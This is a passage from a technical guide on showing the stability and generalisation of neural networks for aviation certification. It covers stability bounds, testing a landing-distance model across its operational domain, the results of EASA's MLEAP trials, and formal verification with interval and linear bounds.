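The penalty makes the algorithm stable. Without it, two very different functions might fit the data almost equally well, and removing one example could change which one the algorithm selects. The penalty curves the objective so that it has a single minimizer. Each example contributes 1/m of the average loss, so removing one changes the objective slightly and moves the minimizer by at most σκ/(2λm) in norm. The output at any input then changes by at most κ times that distance, and the loss by at most σ times the change in output.

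Suppose the landing team fits its model this way to 10,000 recorded landings, with distances expressed as deviations from 1,156 metres, the midpoint of the true range. It measures errors in units of 200 metres and trains on the absolute error, so σ = 1. A common choice of kernel gives κ = 1. When applying the bound, the team counts any error above 200 metres as 200, so M = 1. It sets η to 0.01.

With λ = 0.1, β is 0.0005 and the gap is at most 0.001 + 21 × 0.01517 ≈ 0.32, or 64 metres. With λ = 1, the gap is at most 0.0001 + 3 × 0.01517 ≈ 0.046, or 9 metres.

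| λ | β | Gap at most | In metres | Largest possible deviation of the output from 1,156 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 3.1 | No information | 3,606 m |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.32 | 64 m | 1,140 m |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.046 | 9 m | 361 m |
| 10 | 0.000005 | 0.018 | 4 m | 114 m |

The last column shows the drawback of the stronger regularisation. A model that always returned the midpoint would have an average loss of at most 650/200 = 3.25 and no penalty, so the penalty of the chosen function cannot exceed 3.25, which limits its output. With λ = 1, the output is at most 1,517 metres, but the fastest landing needs 1,806, so the model is at least 289 metres short in the most dangerous condition in the ODD. The bound still holds because it limits only the gap, and strong regularisation raises the training error too. Bousquet and Elisseeff acknowledge that a stable algorithm has to tolerate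 a significant number of training errors, though preferably no more than the noise in the data explains.

Testing on held-out data gives a much tighter bound with fewer landings. If the team tests a fixed model on 10,000 held-out landings, the expected error exceeds the measured error by at most 0.015, or 3 metres, at the same confidence. Reducing this margin to 0.05 requires about 920 held-out landings, whereas the stability bound with λ = 0.1 requires about 406,000 training landings. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019) acknowledge in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* that a test set gives a very good estimate, but they justify the theory by the insight it offers into learning algorithms and by cases where extra data are scarce.

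For objective LM-11, the intermediate result about outputs is more useful than the gap. With λ = 0.1, replacing one landing changes the output by at most 0.001 units, or 0.2 metres, at every possible input. Replacing 1 per cent of the landings changes it by at most 20 metres, which is within the crew's reserve of runway. No number of retraining runs could establish these limits for every possible replacement.

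### Stochastic gradient descent

Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which picks a training example at random for each adjustment of the weights. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) showed that this procedure is stable if it doesn't run for too long.

The analysis compares two training runs that have the same starting weights and the same random picks, but whose training sets differ in one example. It tracks the distance between the two sets of weights. Let G be the most that the loss can change per unit change in the weights, and let αₜ be the size of step t. At each step, the runs pick either an example that both training sets share or the one that differs.

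- With probability 1 − 1/m, both runs pick an example they share. If the loss is a convex function of the weights and the steps are small enough, the update cannot push the runs further apart.
- With probability 1/m, they pick the example that differs. The distance then grows by at most 2αₜG.

Adding up the expected growth over T steps, and multiplying by G to turn distance into loss, gives

γ ≤ (2G²/m)(α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T)

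Here γ is the uniform stability for replacing an example, which is at most 2β, and it also bounds the expected gap directly. With G = 1, m = 10,000 and a constant step of 0.01, each pass through the data adds 0.02 to the bound. The bound is 0.2 after ten passes and reaches 1, the largest possible loss when M = 1, after 50. More training lowers the training error but loosens the bound, so the best stopping point balances the two. If the loss also curves upwards by at least μ in every direction, this curvature draws the runs back together, and the bound is 2G²/(μm) however long training lasts. A convex loss meets this condition when the developer adds a penalty on the weights.

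The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, and shared examples can then push the runs apart. If B limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes, each shared step can multiply the distance by up to 1 + αₜB. Hardt and colleagues get round this by noting that the runs are identical until one of them meets the example that differs, which usually takes a while. If the steps have shrunk enough by then, the distance has little opportunity to grow. For step sizes of at most c/t and a loss between 0 and 1, with q = Bc, they prove

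γ ≤ (1 + 1/q)/(m − 1) × (2cG²)^(1/(q+1)) × T^(q/(q+1))

For ten passes through 10,000 examples with G = B = c = 1, the bound is 0.09. If the slope can change ten times as quickly (B = 10), the bound rises to 4.1 and is uninformative. The developer can lower it to 0.03 by reducing c to 0.1, but the step sizes then add up to only 1.2 over all 100,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for a constant step of 0.01. A network kept so close to its random starting weights may learn very little. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) still gives the same formula, with the same c/t limit on step size, in its review of stability results for non-convex losses.

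Hardt and colleagues also explain why some common training techniques improve stability. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, reduces the effective value of B. Clipping large gradients limits G. Dropout, which leaves out a random part of each update, reduces G's effective value.

The result does not cover changes in the random seed, because both runs in the proof use the same random choices. An applicant who cites it for LM-11 still has to measure the effect of random starting weights by retraining.

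### Sharper bounds and their constants

The 2002 bound multiplies γ by about √m. If γ is about 1/√m, which is common, the two cancel, and collecting more data doesn't shrink the bound. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2018) replaced γ√m with √γ, so the bound does shrink, but slowly. Their 2019 paper, *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, reduced this term to γ, apart from logarithmic factors in m. Bousquet and colleagues then gave a shorter proof that removed one of those factors. An August 2026 preprint by Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed the last one.

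These results are sharper in how they scale with m, but their constants are large. Where a paper supplies explicit constants for the gap's moments (averages of its powers), Markov's inequality converts them into a bound with failure probability η. For Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's result, with p = ln(1/η) and η no greater than about 0.13, this gives

gap ≤ e(33pγ + M√(2p/m))

The table shows the bounds for the kernel method, with M = 1 and η = 0.01. In both columns, γ = 2β = 0.001.

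| Bound | Stability term without constants and η | 10,000 examples, λ = 0.1 | 1,000,000 examples, λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | √m γ | 0.32 | 3.0 |
| Bousquet and colleagues | γ log m | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | γ | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The oldest bound, from 2002, is the tightest at 10,000 examples, so developers with small datasets should use it rather than assume that a later result will improve their figure. At a million examples, only the newest bound is below 1, and its value of 0.42 is still far too large for a safety argument.

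Future work may improve the constants in these bounds, but not the rate. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) proves that the gap of some uniformly stable algorithms is of order γ + M/√m. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, extends this to high confidence by constructing an algorithm whose gap matches the newest upper bound up to constant factors. The algorithm is artificial, with a number of input features that typically grows exponentially with m, and no developer would use it, but it shows that a stronger guarantee requires more information about the algorithm or the data than γ and M.

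### Deep networks

The kernel theorem does not apply to deep networks, and the theorem for non-convex gradient descent requires unrealistically small step sizes. A more basic obstacle is that large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels.

Suppose a network trains for long enough to fit random "runway" and "no runway" labels perfectly. Its training error is zero, but its expected error on new images is a half, because it can only guess. Since γ bounds the expected gap between these two errors, γ is at least a half. Uniform stability covers every possible training set, so the same γ applies when the labels are correct, and no bound derived from it can fall below a half, even if the network performs very well on real images. Hardt and colleagues propose limiting training time, because a network that fits its data quickly has less opportunity to memorise it. This works only if training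 stops before the network could have fitted random labels.

Two of Jordan's networks picked at random will disagree about 46 per cent of the time on whether they classify the image correctly, since 36 per cent of the networks got it right. Summers and Dinneen's experiment with a single altered weight suggests that replacing one training example may disturb training as much as changing the random seed does. If so, the loss on that image is highly unstable, and no better proof could make the worst-case bound small. The loss averaged over many runs may still barely change when an example is replaced, so weaker forms of stability could hold.

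Bousquet and colleagues point out that stability theory can cover a model that fits its training data exactly, such as a nearest-neighbour model. The bound is then based on the leave-one-out error, which the developer measures by training the model without each example in turn and testing it on that example. For a one-nearest-neighbour classifier with 10,000 examples and η = 0.01, Bousquet and Elisseeff's formula gives an expected error at most 0.19 above the leave-one-out error. Calculating the leave-one-out error exactly for a deep network with the same number of examples would take 10,000 training runs.

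Theorists have mostly responded by replacing worst-case stability with weaker conditions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, notes that uniform stability can be too strong a condition for large non-convex models and that much modern work uses weaker or data-dependent notions. The random-label argument does not apply to these notions because they average over the training sets that real data would produce, which do not have random labels. Other families of bounds depend on how much information the trained model retains about its training data. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) reports that no usable bound on that quantity is known for commonly used optimisers, and presents stability as a way around the problem. To use stability instead, the developer still needs a stability constant for those optimisers.

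Some recent results address deep networks directly. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) studies networks that fit their data exactly with the smallest possible weights. It identifies conditions under which the gap tends to zero as the dataset grows, but does not give a number for any particular dataset. *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss-Newton in Overparameterized Models* (2025) gives bounds for finite datasets, but for training with stochastic Gauss-Newton rather than ordinary gradient descent.

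The most promising way to get a numerical bound is to compute the stability of a particular training run. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, note that formulas derived before training give vacuous bounds even for small networks, which would include one for landing distance. They instead use a tool called Abstract Gradient Training, which follows training step by step and keeps an interval for each weight. The interval contains every value the weight could have taken if any one training example had been different. The tool then uses the final intervals to calculate how much the loss could have changed.

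This certifies stability only around the dataset the developer has, but the expected gap depends on all the datasets the developer might have drawn. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker therefore also certify the effect of replacing k examples at once, and give less weight to datasets further from the real one. With 10,000 examples and a typical setting, the weight is e^(−k/100). For η = 0.01, the expected gap is at most about 5.2 times the largest weighted value. The method doesn't assume convexity, but the bound is finite only if the intervals stay bounded when many examples change.

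Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker report bounds that are orders of magnitude tighter than those of other sound methods, on problems ranging from toy datasets to the classification heads of large language models. A team that trains only the head, which is the final part of a network, and leaves the pre-trained part unchanged could reasonably try the method. For a deep network trained from start to finish, none of these results supplies a number that would be useful in a safety case. A much tighter bound can also still be vacuous, for example if it falls from 10,000 to 10.

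### What a bound means for the ODD

Objectives LM-04 and LM-14 deal with generalisation bounds, separately from LM-11. EASA divided the MLEAP research project in the same way, with one task on quantifying generalisation guarantees and another on robustness and stability. A stability bound can contribute to both subjects, but for most networks the generalisation figure will come from held-out data and the evidence for LM-11 will come from retraining.

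All the bounds on the gap assume that the training examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the landings in operation. Aviation data often violate this assumption. Ten thousand video frames from 50 approaches may carry little more information than 50 independent examples, and with m = 50 the sampling term alone is 0.21 instead of 0.015. Developers also collect extra examples of rare conditions, which is good practice, but the bound then applies to the enriched mixture, not to ordinary operation.

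Even when the assumptions hold, the bound limits only an average, which can stay small even if the model fails across a whole region of the ODD. Ground speeds above 80 m/s make up about 3 per cent of the simplified landing ODD. If a model were wrong by 200 metres or more on all of those landings, and the team capped each error at 200 metres, these errors would add only about 6 metres to the average. A small gap also does not limit how sharply the output changes with a small change in wind or airspeed.

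## Testing the trained model across the operational design domain

The team has to test the frozen landing network itself to find out how sharply its output changes with a small change in wind or airspeed. Objective LM-12 calls for this over the whole ODD, which contains infinitely many possible inputs, so the team can only test a sample. The value of the result depends on which points the team tests and how thoroughly it searches around each one for a small change that shifts the output sharply.

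### A test procedure

For the simplified landing network, with airspeed and headwind as its only inputs, the procedure could run as follows.

1. Divide the ODD into regions. Four ranges of airspeed and four of headwind, each 5 m/s wide, give 16 regions. If the correct answer jumps somewhere, a boundary should follow the jump.
2. Choose test points in every region. Nominal points come from the distribution declared in the ODD. The team adds edge cases at the limits of one parameter, corner cases where limits meet, and any singular points.
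3. Around each point, search for the perturbation within the sensor errors (1 m/s of airspeed and 1.5 m/s of headwind) that changes the output most.
4. Divide that change by the tolerance ε at the point. A ratio of 1 or more is a violation.
5. Report the largest ratio and the number of violations for each region, and keep the inputs that produced them.

The fourth step is necessary because the tolerance varies over the ODD. The table gives invented results for five points.

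| Test point | Airspeed, headwind | Largest change found | Tolerance ε | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow corner | 60, 15 m/s | 61 m | 78 m | 0.78 |
| Nominal | 70, 5 m/s | 86 m | 103 m | 0.84 |
| Edge (tailwind) | 70, −5 m/s | 97 m | 115 m | 0.84 |
| Edge (airspeed) | 80, 5 m/s | 101 m | 115 m | 0.88 |
| Fast corner | 80, −5 m/s | 139 m | 128 m | 1.09 |

The average ratio is below 0.9, but the network fails at the fast corner. A single figure for the whole ODD would either hide this failure or, if it were the maximum, not show that the other four points passed easily.

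The team can list the singular points of the task, such as the water depth at which a larger margin applies, and test on both sides of each. Many networks also have singular points of their own, because they are built from units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network has a kink, where it has no derivative, wherever a unit switches on or off. With thousands of units, there are too many kinks to list, so the team has to rely on the search in step 3 to deal with them.

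Gariel and colleagues give a small example of reporting by region, for a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. Its average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, was 79 per cent on 379 test images. When they divided the images into four bins by distance, up to 1,500 metres, the network did better at close range than further away. They measured accuracy, but the same division would work for stability. The number of images per bin falls quickly, however, from an average of 95 with four distance bins to 24 if a second parameter with four ranges is added.

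### Searching for the worst perturbation

The simplest search adds random noise within the sensor errors many times and keeps the largest output change. A grid search tries fixed perturbations instead, for example the corners of the box of possible errors. A gradient-guided search uses the network's slope. If each input is measured in units of its own sensor error, the first step is

x′ = x + δ · sign(∇f(x))

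where ∇f(x) lists the slope of the output in each input, and sign keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. Every input therefore moves to its limit in the direction that raises the output, and a second step with a minus sign finds the largest fall. In the landing network the output rises with airspeed and falls with headwind, so the search goes straight to an airspeed reading 1 m/s too high and a headwind reading 1.5 m/s too low.

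The number of inputs affects how well the three methods work. The figures below are for a model that is almost linear within the box. Those for random noise are medians, with each error uniformly distributed within its limits.

| Search around one point | Share of the worst change found, two inputs | Share found, ten inputs with equal effects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random perturbations | 92% | 48% |
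| 10,000 random perturbations | 99% | 68% |
| All corners of the box | 100% (4 evaluations) | 100% (1,024 evaluations) |
| One gradient step each way | 100% | 100% |

Random noise tests sensitivity adequately when a model has two inputs but poorly when it has ten, because ten errors seldom all reach their limits in the worst direction at once. A team that tests a ten-input network with 100 random perturbations per point could report half the true sensitivity. Testing every corner, meaning every combination of inputs at their error limits, is impractical for a camera image because the number of corners doubles with each input.

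Most networks curve within the box, so a gradient search takes many small steps, recalculating the slope after each one and staying inside the box. It then starts again from several random points in case the first climb ended on a minor peak. The search can fail completely on the jagged function from the first section, which alternates between 0 and 1 on narrow strips. That function is flat almost everywhere, so its slope is zero and the search never moves. Random noise finds a jump on about half of its tries if the strips are much narrower than δ. Gradient search has the same problem when software rounds the network's output or converts it into a label before the test measures it.

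A sensible search therefore takes gradient steps from random starting points and, where there are few inputs, also checks the corners. Whatever methods are combined, the largest change found is only a lower limit on the true maximum. An upper limit requires a mathematical proof.

### How much of the domain the tests cover

Conventional software testing measures coverage as the share of the code that the tests execute. This measure is almost worthless for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage. Testers therefore have to measure coverage of the inputs instead.

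Suppose an ODD has eight parameters and the team tests each at five levels.

| What the tests must include | Number of items | Fewest tests that could include them |
|---|---|---|
| Every level of every parameter | 40 | 5 |
| Every pair of levels of two parameters | 700 | 25 |
| Every triple of levels of three parameters | 7,000 | 125 |
| Every full combination | 390,625 | 390,625 |

There are 28 ways to choose two parameters out of eight, and each choice has 25 pairs of levels, for a total of 700 pairs. Each test covers 28 of them, so the theoretical minimum is 25 tests, and a few dozen are enough in practice. Dependencies between parameters put some pairs outside the ODD, which reduces the number of pairs to cover.

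Covering pairs is appealing because it takes few tests, but those tests can miss faults that occur only when three conditions combine. Fifty tests contain at most 2,800 of the 7,000 triples, so they leave out at least 60 per cent. The landing near maximum mass, with a tailwind, on a wet runway could easily be one of those left out.

Under LM-16 in EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, pairwise coverage is enough for performance, but stability requires coverage of the whole ODD. The stricter requirement makes sense because performance often varies gradually enough that testing a few levels shows the pattern, while instability can occur in a narrow band between two levels. For example, five levels of airspeed between 60 and 80 m/s are 5 m/s apart, so a perturbation of 1 m/s around each level leaves gaps untested.

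Testers can measure how much of the ODD they have covered by dividing it into boxes the size of the perturbation and searching from the centre of each. The landing network needs 70 boxes, ten along the airspeed range and seven along the headwind range. An ODD with eight parameters, each with a range 20 times as wide as its sensor error, needs 10⁸ boxes. At a millisecond per box, the search would take 28 hours, which is feasible for a small network. Twelve parameters would need 10¹² boxes and 32 years. Even a complete sweep compares each centre only with the points around it, not every pair of nearby points, but a reviewer can at least check what share of the boxes was tested.

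In a separate objective, DM-08, EASA asks the applicant to verify that the test data set covers the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but it does not specify that level. Recorded landings alone rarely cover the corners of the ODD well enough. To test stability there, the team can fill the gaps with synthetic landings.

### What a clean test result proves

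When a team can't test every box, it can draw points at random and make a statistical claim. Let p be the share of inputs at which the search finds a violation. The chance that n independent random tests find none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which leads to the same 95 per cent limit as for training runs without a failure:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Random tests, no violation | Upper limit on the violation rate | Chance of missing a failing region that fills 1/10,000 of the space |
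|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | Practically zero |

With 3,000 tests, the claim that violations affect at most 0.1 per cent of inputs is correct, but it would still hold if there were ten failing regions, each covering one ten-thousandth of the inputs. A rate of 0.1 per cent would mean violations in 100 of 100,000 landings drawn from the same distribution. For a small network, the remedy is to run more tests, since 300,000 tests at a millisecond each take five minutes.

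The formula assumes that the tests are independent draws from the distribution the claim is about. Three thousand landings spread evenly over the ODD support a claim about the share of the ODD that fails, but they support a claim about the share of real flights only if those flights are spread in the same way. If real landings cluster in one corner, a violation there could affect far more than 0.1 per cent of them. Points an engineer chose because they looked difficult are valuable tests, but they don't count towards n.

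Independence is the harder condition to meet with camera data. If 3,000 video frames from 50 approaches amount to only about 50 independent tests, the upper limit is 5.8 per cent. Gariel and colleagues want the certification data to come from different flights than the development data, and preferably from an independent party. They also recommend sampling conditions in roughly the proportions that occur in operation, which is necessary to support a claim about operation.

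Claims about single regions need more tests. Only about 94 of 3,000 evenly spread tests have ground speeds above 80 m/s, and those 94 alone put an upper bound of about 3 per cent on the violation rate in that region. If the team instead runs 3,000 tests in each of the 16 regions, it can put an upper bound of 0.19 per cent on the rate in all of them at once. This is higher than 0.1 per cent because making 16 claims at once increases the chance that at least one is wrong.

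If a test finds a violation, the team can't retrain the network, repeat the same 3,000 tests and claim 0.1 per cent. Retraining has fitted the network to pass at a point in the sample, so the sample is no longer independent of the model. The team can still use the old tests as a regression check, but it needs new ones to support the statistical claim.

### Finding rare failures

Rare-event methods spend more of the tests where failure is likely and correct for the bias afterwards. In importance sampling, the team draws inputs from a distribution q that favours suspicious conditions, instead of the distribution p that the claim is about. Each violation then counts in proportion to p(x)/q(x):

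violation rate ≈ (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if test i finds a violation and 0 otherwise. Suppose the landing team places half of its 3,000 tests at ground speeds above 80 m/s, because retraining showed that the networks disagree there. Tests are then 16 times as dense in that part of the ODD as even sampling would make them, and each violation counts as a sixteenth. If a failing region of one ten-thousandth lies there, the chance of missing it falls from 74 to 0.8 per cent. If it lies anywhere else, the chance rises to 86 per cent. The method is only as good as the suspicion behind it.

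A second method, called splitting or subset simulation, does not require testers to suspect in advance where the model might fail. It uses the ratio of output change to tolerance as a warning signal.

1. Draw 1,000 random inputs and keep the 100 with the highest ratios.
2. Move in small random steps from these 100 to generate 900 more inputs, rejecting any step that falls below the lowest ratio kept.
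3. Repeat until a good share of the inputs are violations.

Each round multiplies the probability by a tenth. If a tenth of the inputs in the fourth set are violations, the estimated rate is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, after 3,700 tests. With the same number of tests, simple random sampling would find a violation less than a third of the time. Splitting works if the ratio rises gradually towards the failing region. Neither method is likely to find a narrow spike in a part of the ODD where the ratio is otherwise low. Inputs descended from the same ancestor resemble each other, so the simple formula for the upper limit doesn't apply to the result either.

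### Camera images and video

For a vision model, the team has to choose disturbances as well as test points. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) draws on work from automated driving that sorts unusual cases into five levels. For a camera that looks for runways, examples might be a dirty lens (pixel level), snow (domain), an unfamiliar type of marking (object), a truck parked across the threshold (scene), and a truck that drives onto the runway during the approach (scenario). The stability formula applies most naturally to the pixel and domain levels, where a disturbance can grow gradually, whereas a truck is either present or absent.

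A graded test applies one disturbance to the same image at increasing strength and records the strength at which the model's answer first changes. Plotting the share of changed answers against strength shows how close the model is to failing, which a pass or fail at one δ does not. The 2019 benchmark ImageNet-C made this kind of test popular by applying 15 types of damage, such as noise, blur and artificial fog, to ordinary photographs at five strengths. It measures accuracy rather than changes in the answer, and its strengths are not tied to any sensor, so for aviation it is now mainly of historical interest.

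Simulated disturbances can be milder or harsher than real ones. A filter that adds a uniform grey veil is milder than real fog, which hides distant objects more than near ones. A test that lets every pixel in a patch of glare vary independently includes patterns that no lens would produce, and a model may fail only on those. Testers can check for both problems by collecting a modest set of real images in the disturbed condition and comparing the share of changed answers with the simulated share. If the two differ widely, the simulated result is weak evidence, even if it covers many images.

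Video provides realistic small changes without extra work, because successive frames differ slightly in movement, light and sensor noise. The team should measure the share of successive frame pairs in which the model's answer changes but the true answer does not, leaving out moments when an aircraft enters or leaves the picture. At ten frames a second, a rate of 1 per cent means that a detection appears or disappears six times a minute, which a pilot would notice at once.

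Gariel and colleagues label each image with its position in the video so that developers can compare performance from frame to frame, which they consider important for stability. They also suggest an automatic in-flight check for flickering detections. But they measure neither, and write that their framework does not directly address the need to demonstrate stability. To meet that need, they propose storing sets of deliberately disturbed images alongside the ordinary test data.

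### What the MLEAP project found

The MLEAP project provides the broadest set of trials of EASA's stability objectives. When the consortium presented its results in July 2024, it rated the risk that LM-12 would be difficult to implement as low, provided that the ODD is right (EASA, 2024). It rated the risk as medium for LM-13, which covers robustness. It considered LM-11, which covers the learning algorithm, rather easy to set up but at high risk of being difficult to fulfil.

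| Use case | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Crater classifier (space images) | Formal analysis of single images | Stable on most images for 1 brightness level of noise, on few for 2 |
| Road-user detector | Formal analysis with noise on part of an image | Feasible, at 15 to 75 minutes per image |
| Heartbeat classifier | Retraining, accuracy tests and formal analysis | Stability very uneven between classes |
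| Aircraft damage detector | Retraining, formal analysis, blur and brightness tests | Narrow output ranges for single boxes, but sharp losses under blur |
| Air traffic speech-to-text | Altered speed, noise and accents | Tests of speed alone are insufficient |

The formal analysis calculates a range guaranteed to contain every output the model could give for a set of perturbed inputs. It therefore covers all perturbations in that set for one image, while random tests cover some perturbations of many images. Numalis, a consortium member, develops Saimple, the tool used for much of this work, so the trials are not an independent assessment of the tool.

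#### The crater classifier

This model detects whether a small greyscale image contains a crater, with an accuracy above 95 per cent. The MLEAP Consortium allowed every pixel to vary by one brightness level out of 255. The more precise of two versions of the analysis proved the model's output stable on 1,212 of 1,312 images, or 92 per cent. When pixels could vary by two levels, it proved stability on only 157 images, or 12 per cent.

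The drop doesn't show that the model is unstable, because a proof can fail even when the model is stable. The calculated range is always somewhat too wide, and the excess grows with the size of the disturbance. At two levels, the less precise version succeeded on only 72 images, so at least 85 images on which it failed were stable. The consortium leaves open whether the remaining failures are due to the model or the method. EASA lists a search for actual counterexamples as future work. A gradient-guided search could have shown that many of the undecided images were unstable.

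The consortium then modelled two disturbances that would affect a camera in space. Gamma radiation leaves straight streaks of bright pixels, and reflections in the lens cause a halo, which is a pale disc with a brighter rim. The table shows the share of images with a proof of stability.

| Disturbance | Strength (brightness levels) | First class | Second class | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
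| Radiation streak | 15 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Radiation streak | 135 | 94.0% | 60.6% | 80.6% |
| Radiation streak | 255 | 67.5% | 24.6% | 50.3% |
| Halo | 1 | 97.4% | 63.0% | 83.6% |
| Halo | 5 | 87.0% | 19.3% | 59.9% |
| Halo | 10 | 45.4% | 15.5% | 33.4% |

The model withstands an extreme change to a few pixels better than a slight change to many. Even at full strength, when a streak can turn the pixels it covers from black to white, the model is provably stable on half of the images. This supports deriving disturbances from the ODD, since testing with noise on every pixel would have made the model look nearly useless. The consortium attributes the gap between the two classes to inadequate training on one of them, and a single average would have hidden that gap.

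The same results also show how easily the objectives are confused. The MLEAP Consortium puts the streaks and halos under LM-12 in its report and says that it did not carry out the LM-13 study, but EASA lists them under LM-13 on its slides. By EASA's definitions, they are evidence of stability.

#### The heartbeat and road models

The heartbeat classifier sorts recordings into five classes. It was at least 97 per cent accurate on three and a little under 80 per cent accurate on the other two. The MLEAP Consortium then checked stability for each class at two strengths of disturbance. At the second strength, more than two-thirds of the recordings in one of the two less accurate classes became unstable. Several of the unstable recordings were mislabelled, so the check exposed errors in the data as well as in the model.

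The consortium also tested the learning algorithm by removing a single recording and retraining. Accuracy changed by about 1 per cent in either direction on the training data, but by about 10 per cent on the test data. This is a surprisingly large effect for one recording in such a large dataset, and much larger than the differences in average accuracy that Summers and Dinneen found between image classifiers. It more likely reflects unreliable training in general than the importance of particular recordings. Repeating the training several times without removing a recording would show how much accuracy varies anyway.

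The main finding for the road-user detector is how much time and storage the analysis needs. Each analysis covered noise on 1 to 15 per cent of one image and took 15 to 75 minutes, so 3,000 images would take between one and five months on the same machine. The output files also reached hundreds of gigabytes until the analysis filtered out candidate boxes that the detector would never display.

#### The aviation models

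The damage detector finds dents and lightning strikes in photographs of aircraft. It has more than 21 million parameters, so the consortium replaced one of its mathematical components with a simpler one to make the analysis computationally feasible. On a small test set, the change raised average precision from 52 to 80 per cent for one class of dent and lowered it from 67 to 15 per cent for another. The simplified detector is clearly a different model, so a stability result for it can't support a claim about the original.

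The formal analysis gave very narrow output ranges for three boxes on one photograph. The third box's score for whether it contained an object ranged from 0.448 to 0.462. Even this small change could determine whether the box appeared if the system displayed only boxes scoring above 0.45. In separate tests on the original model, blur and changes in brightness greatly reduced performance on one class of dent and reduced it less on the other, according to EASA. These tests are more relevant to users than the narrow ranges because hangar photographs are often blurred or badly lit.

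Speech recognition for air traffic control was harder to cover. The consortium changed the speed of recordings and tested noise in combination with accent. It concluded that changing the speed is too narrow a test and that the ODD requires more specific disturbances. These depend on either recordings from outside databases, which may be biased, or human judgement, which limits how far the result applies. The remaining use case, a collision-avoidance system for drones called ACAS Xu, has only a few numerical inputs, so it suits the formal methods that are hard to apply to images and sound.

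### The Collins cruise-level network

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. The company chose this function as a trial because the pilot makes the decision and the function has assurance level D, so an error would do little harm.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins gave the FAA a white paper with three kinds of evidence. The first described the network, its intended use and its ODD. The second covered the training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure, tools and settings. The third consisted of test results for accuracy, reliability and the criteria of the advisory function. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing airworthiness requirements, and recorded this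 in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. The network was only one part of a larger piece of software, but the FAA did not relax the assurance requirements on that account.

An approved issue paper settles the method of compliance but does not approve the equipment. The published account includes no test figures and does not mention a separate stability test. One of its three authors, Darren Cofer, works for Collins, so the account is also the applicant's version of events. It shows that the FAA will consider test evidence for a small advisory network, but not how many tests would be enough.

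Stability may be more prominent in later projects. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics for which it expects applicants to set requirements and supply evidence. One is sensitivity, which Bezzecchi and colleagues define as the change in the output with respect to an input perturbation. The landing team measures this quantity in each region. The same table of results could therefore serve both authorities, as long as the applicant adds the tolerance ε, which the FAA's definition leaves out.

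## Proving stability over whole regions of input

A verifier is a program that can prove an upper limit on the output change, which a search cannot do. It takes the frozen network, a region of inputs and a limit on the output, and calculates whether any input in the region could break the limit. It passes the whole region through the network's arithmetic as a set instead of trying inputs one at a time.

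The user normally describes the violation to the verifier, for example an input within δ of x whose output differs from f(x) by ε or more. If the verifier shows that no such input exists, it has proved stability around x. If it finds such an input, it returns the input as a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network. The verifier may also run out of time or precision without reaching either result.

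### Intervals and linear bounds

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to verify by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

ReLU is the usual name for units that switch on and off at zero, and ReLU(h) is the larger of h and 0. The output at (1, 0) is 0. Suppose each input can be wrong by up to 0.1 and the tolerance ε is 0.3.

The simplest method, interval propagation, replaces every number in the calculation with its lowest and highest possible values.

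1. x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1.
2. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ therefore lie between 0.8 and 1.2.
3. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLU units leave them unchanged.
4. The output lies between 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 and 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4.

The network is stable here, although a limit of ±0.4 is too loose to prove it for a tolerance of 0.3. Both units pass their inputs through, so f = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, and the true range is ±0.2. Interval propagation gives the wider range because it treats the two units as if they had separate inputs. An output of 0.4 would require x₁ to be 1.1 in the first unit and 0.9 in the second at the same time.

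Linear bounds avoid this mistake by carrying formulas in x₁ and x₂ through the network instead of numbers. The x₁ terms then cancel, and the verifier gets ±0.2 in one pass. Zonotopes, which are also common, have the same advantage. They represent each value as a centre plus multiples of shared error terms, each between −1 and 1, so errors that cancel in the network also cancel in the bound.

The bounds become loose when a unit can switch on or off within the region. If both inputs to the same network run from 0 to 1, the unit's input h = x₁ − x₂ can be anything from −1 to 1. No single straight line matches the ReLU over that range, so the verifier encloses it between two lines. The lower line can be 0 and the upper line (h + 1)/2.

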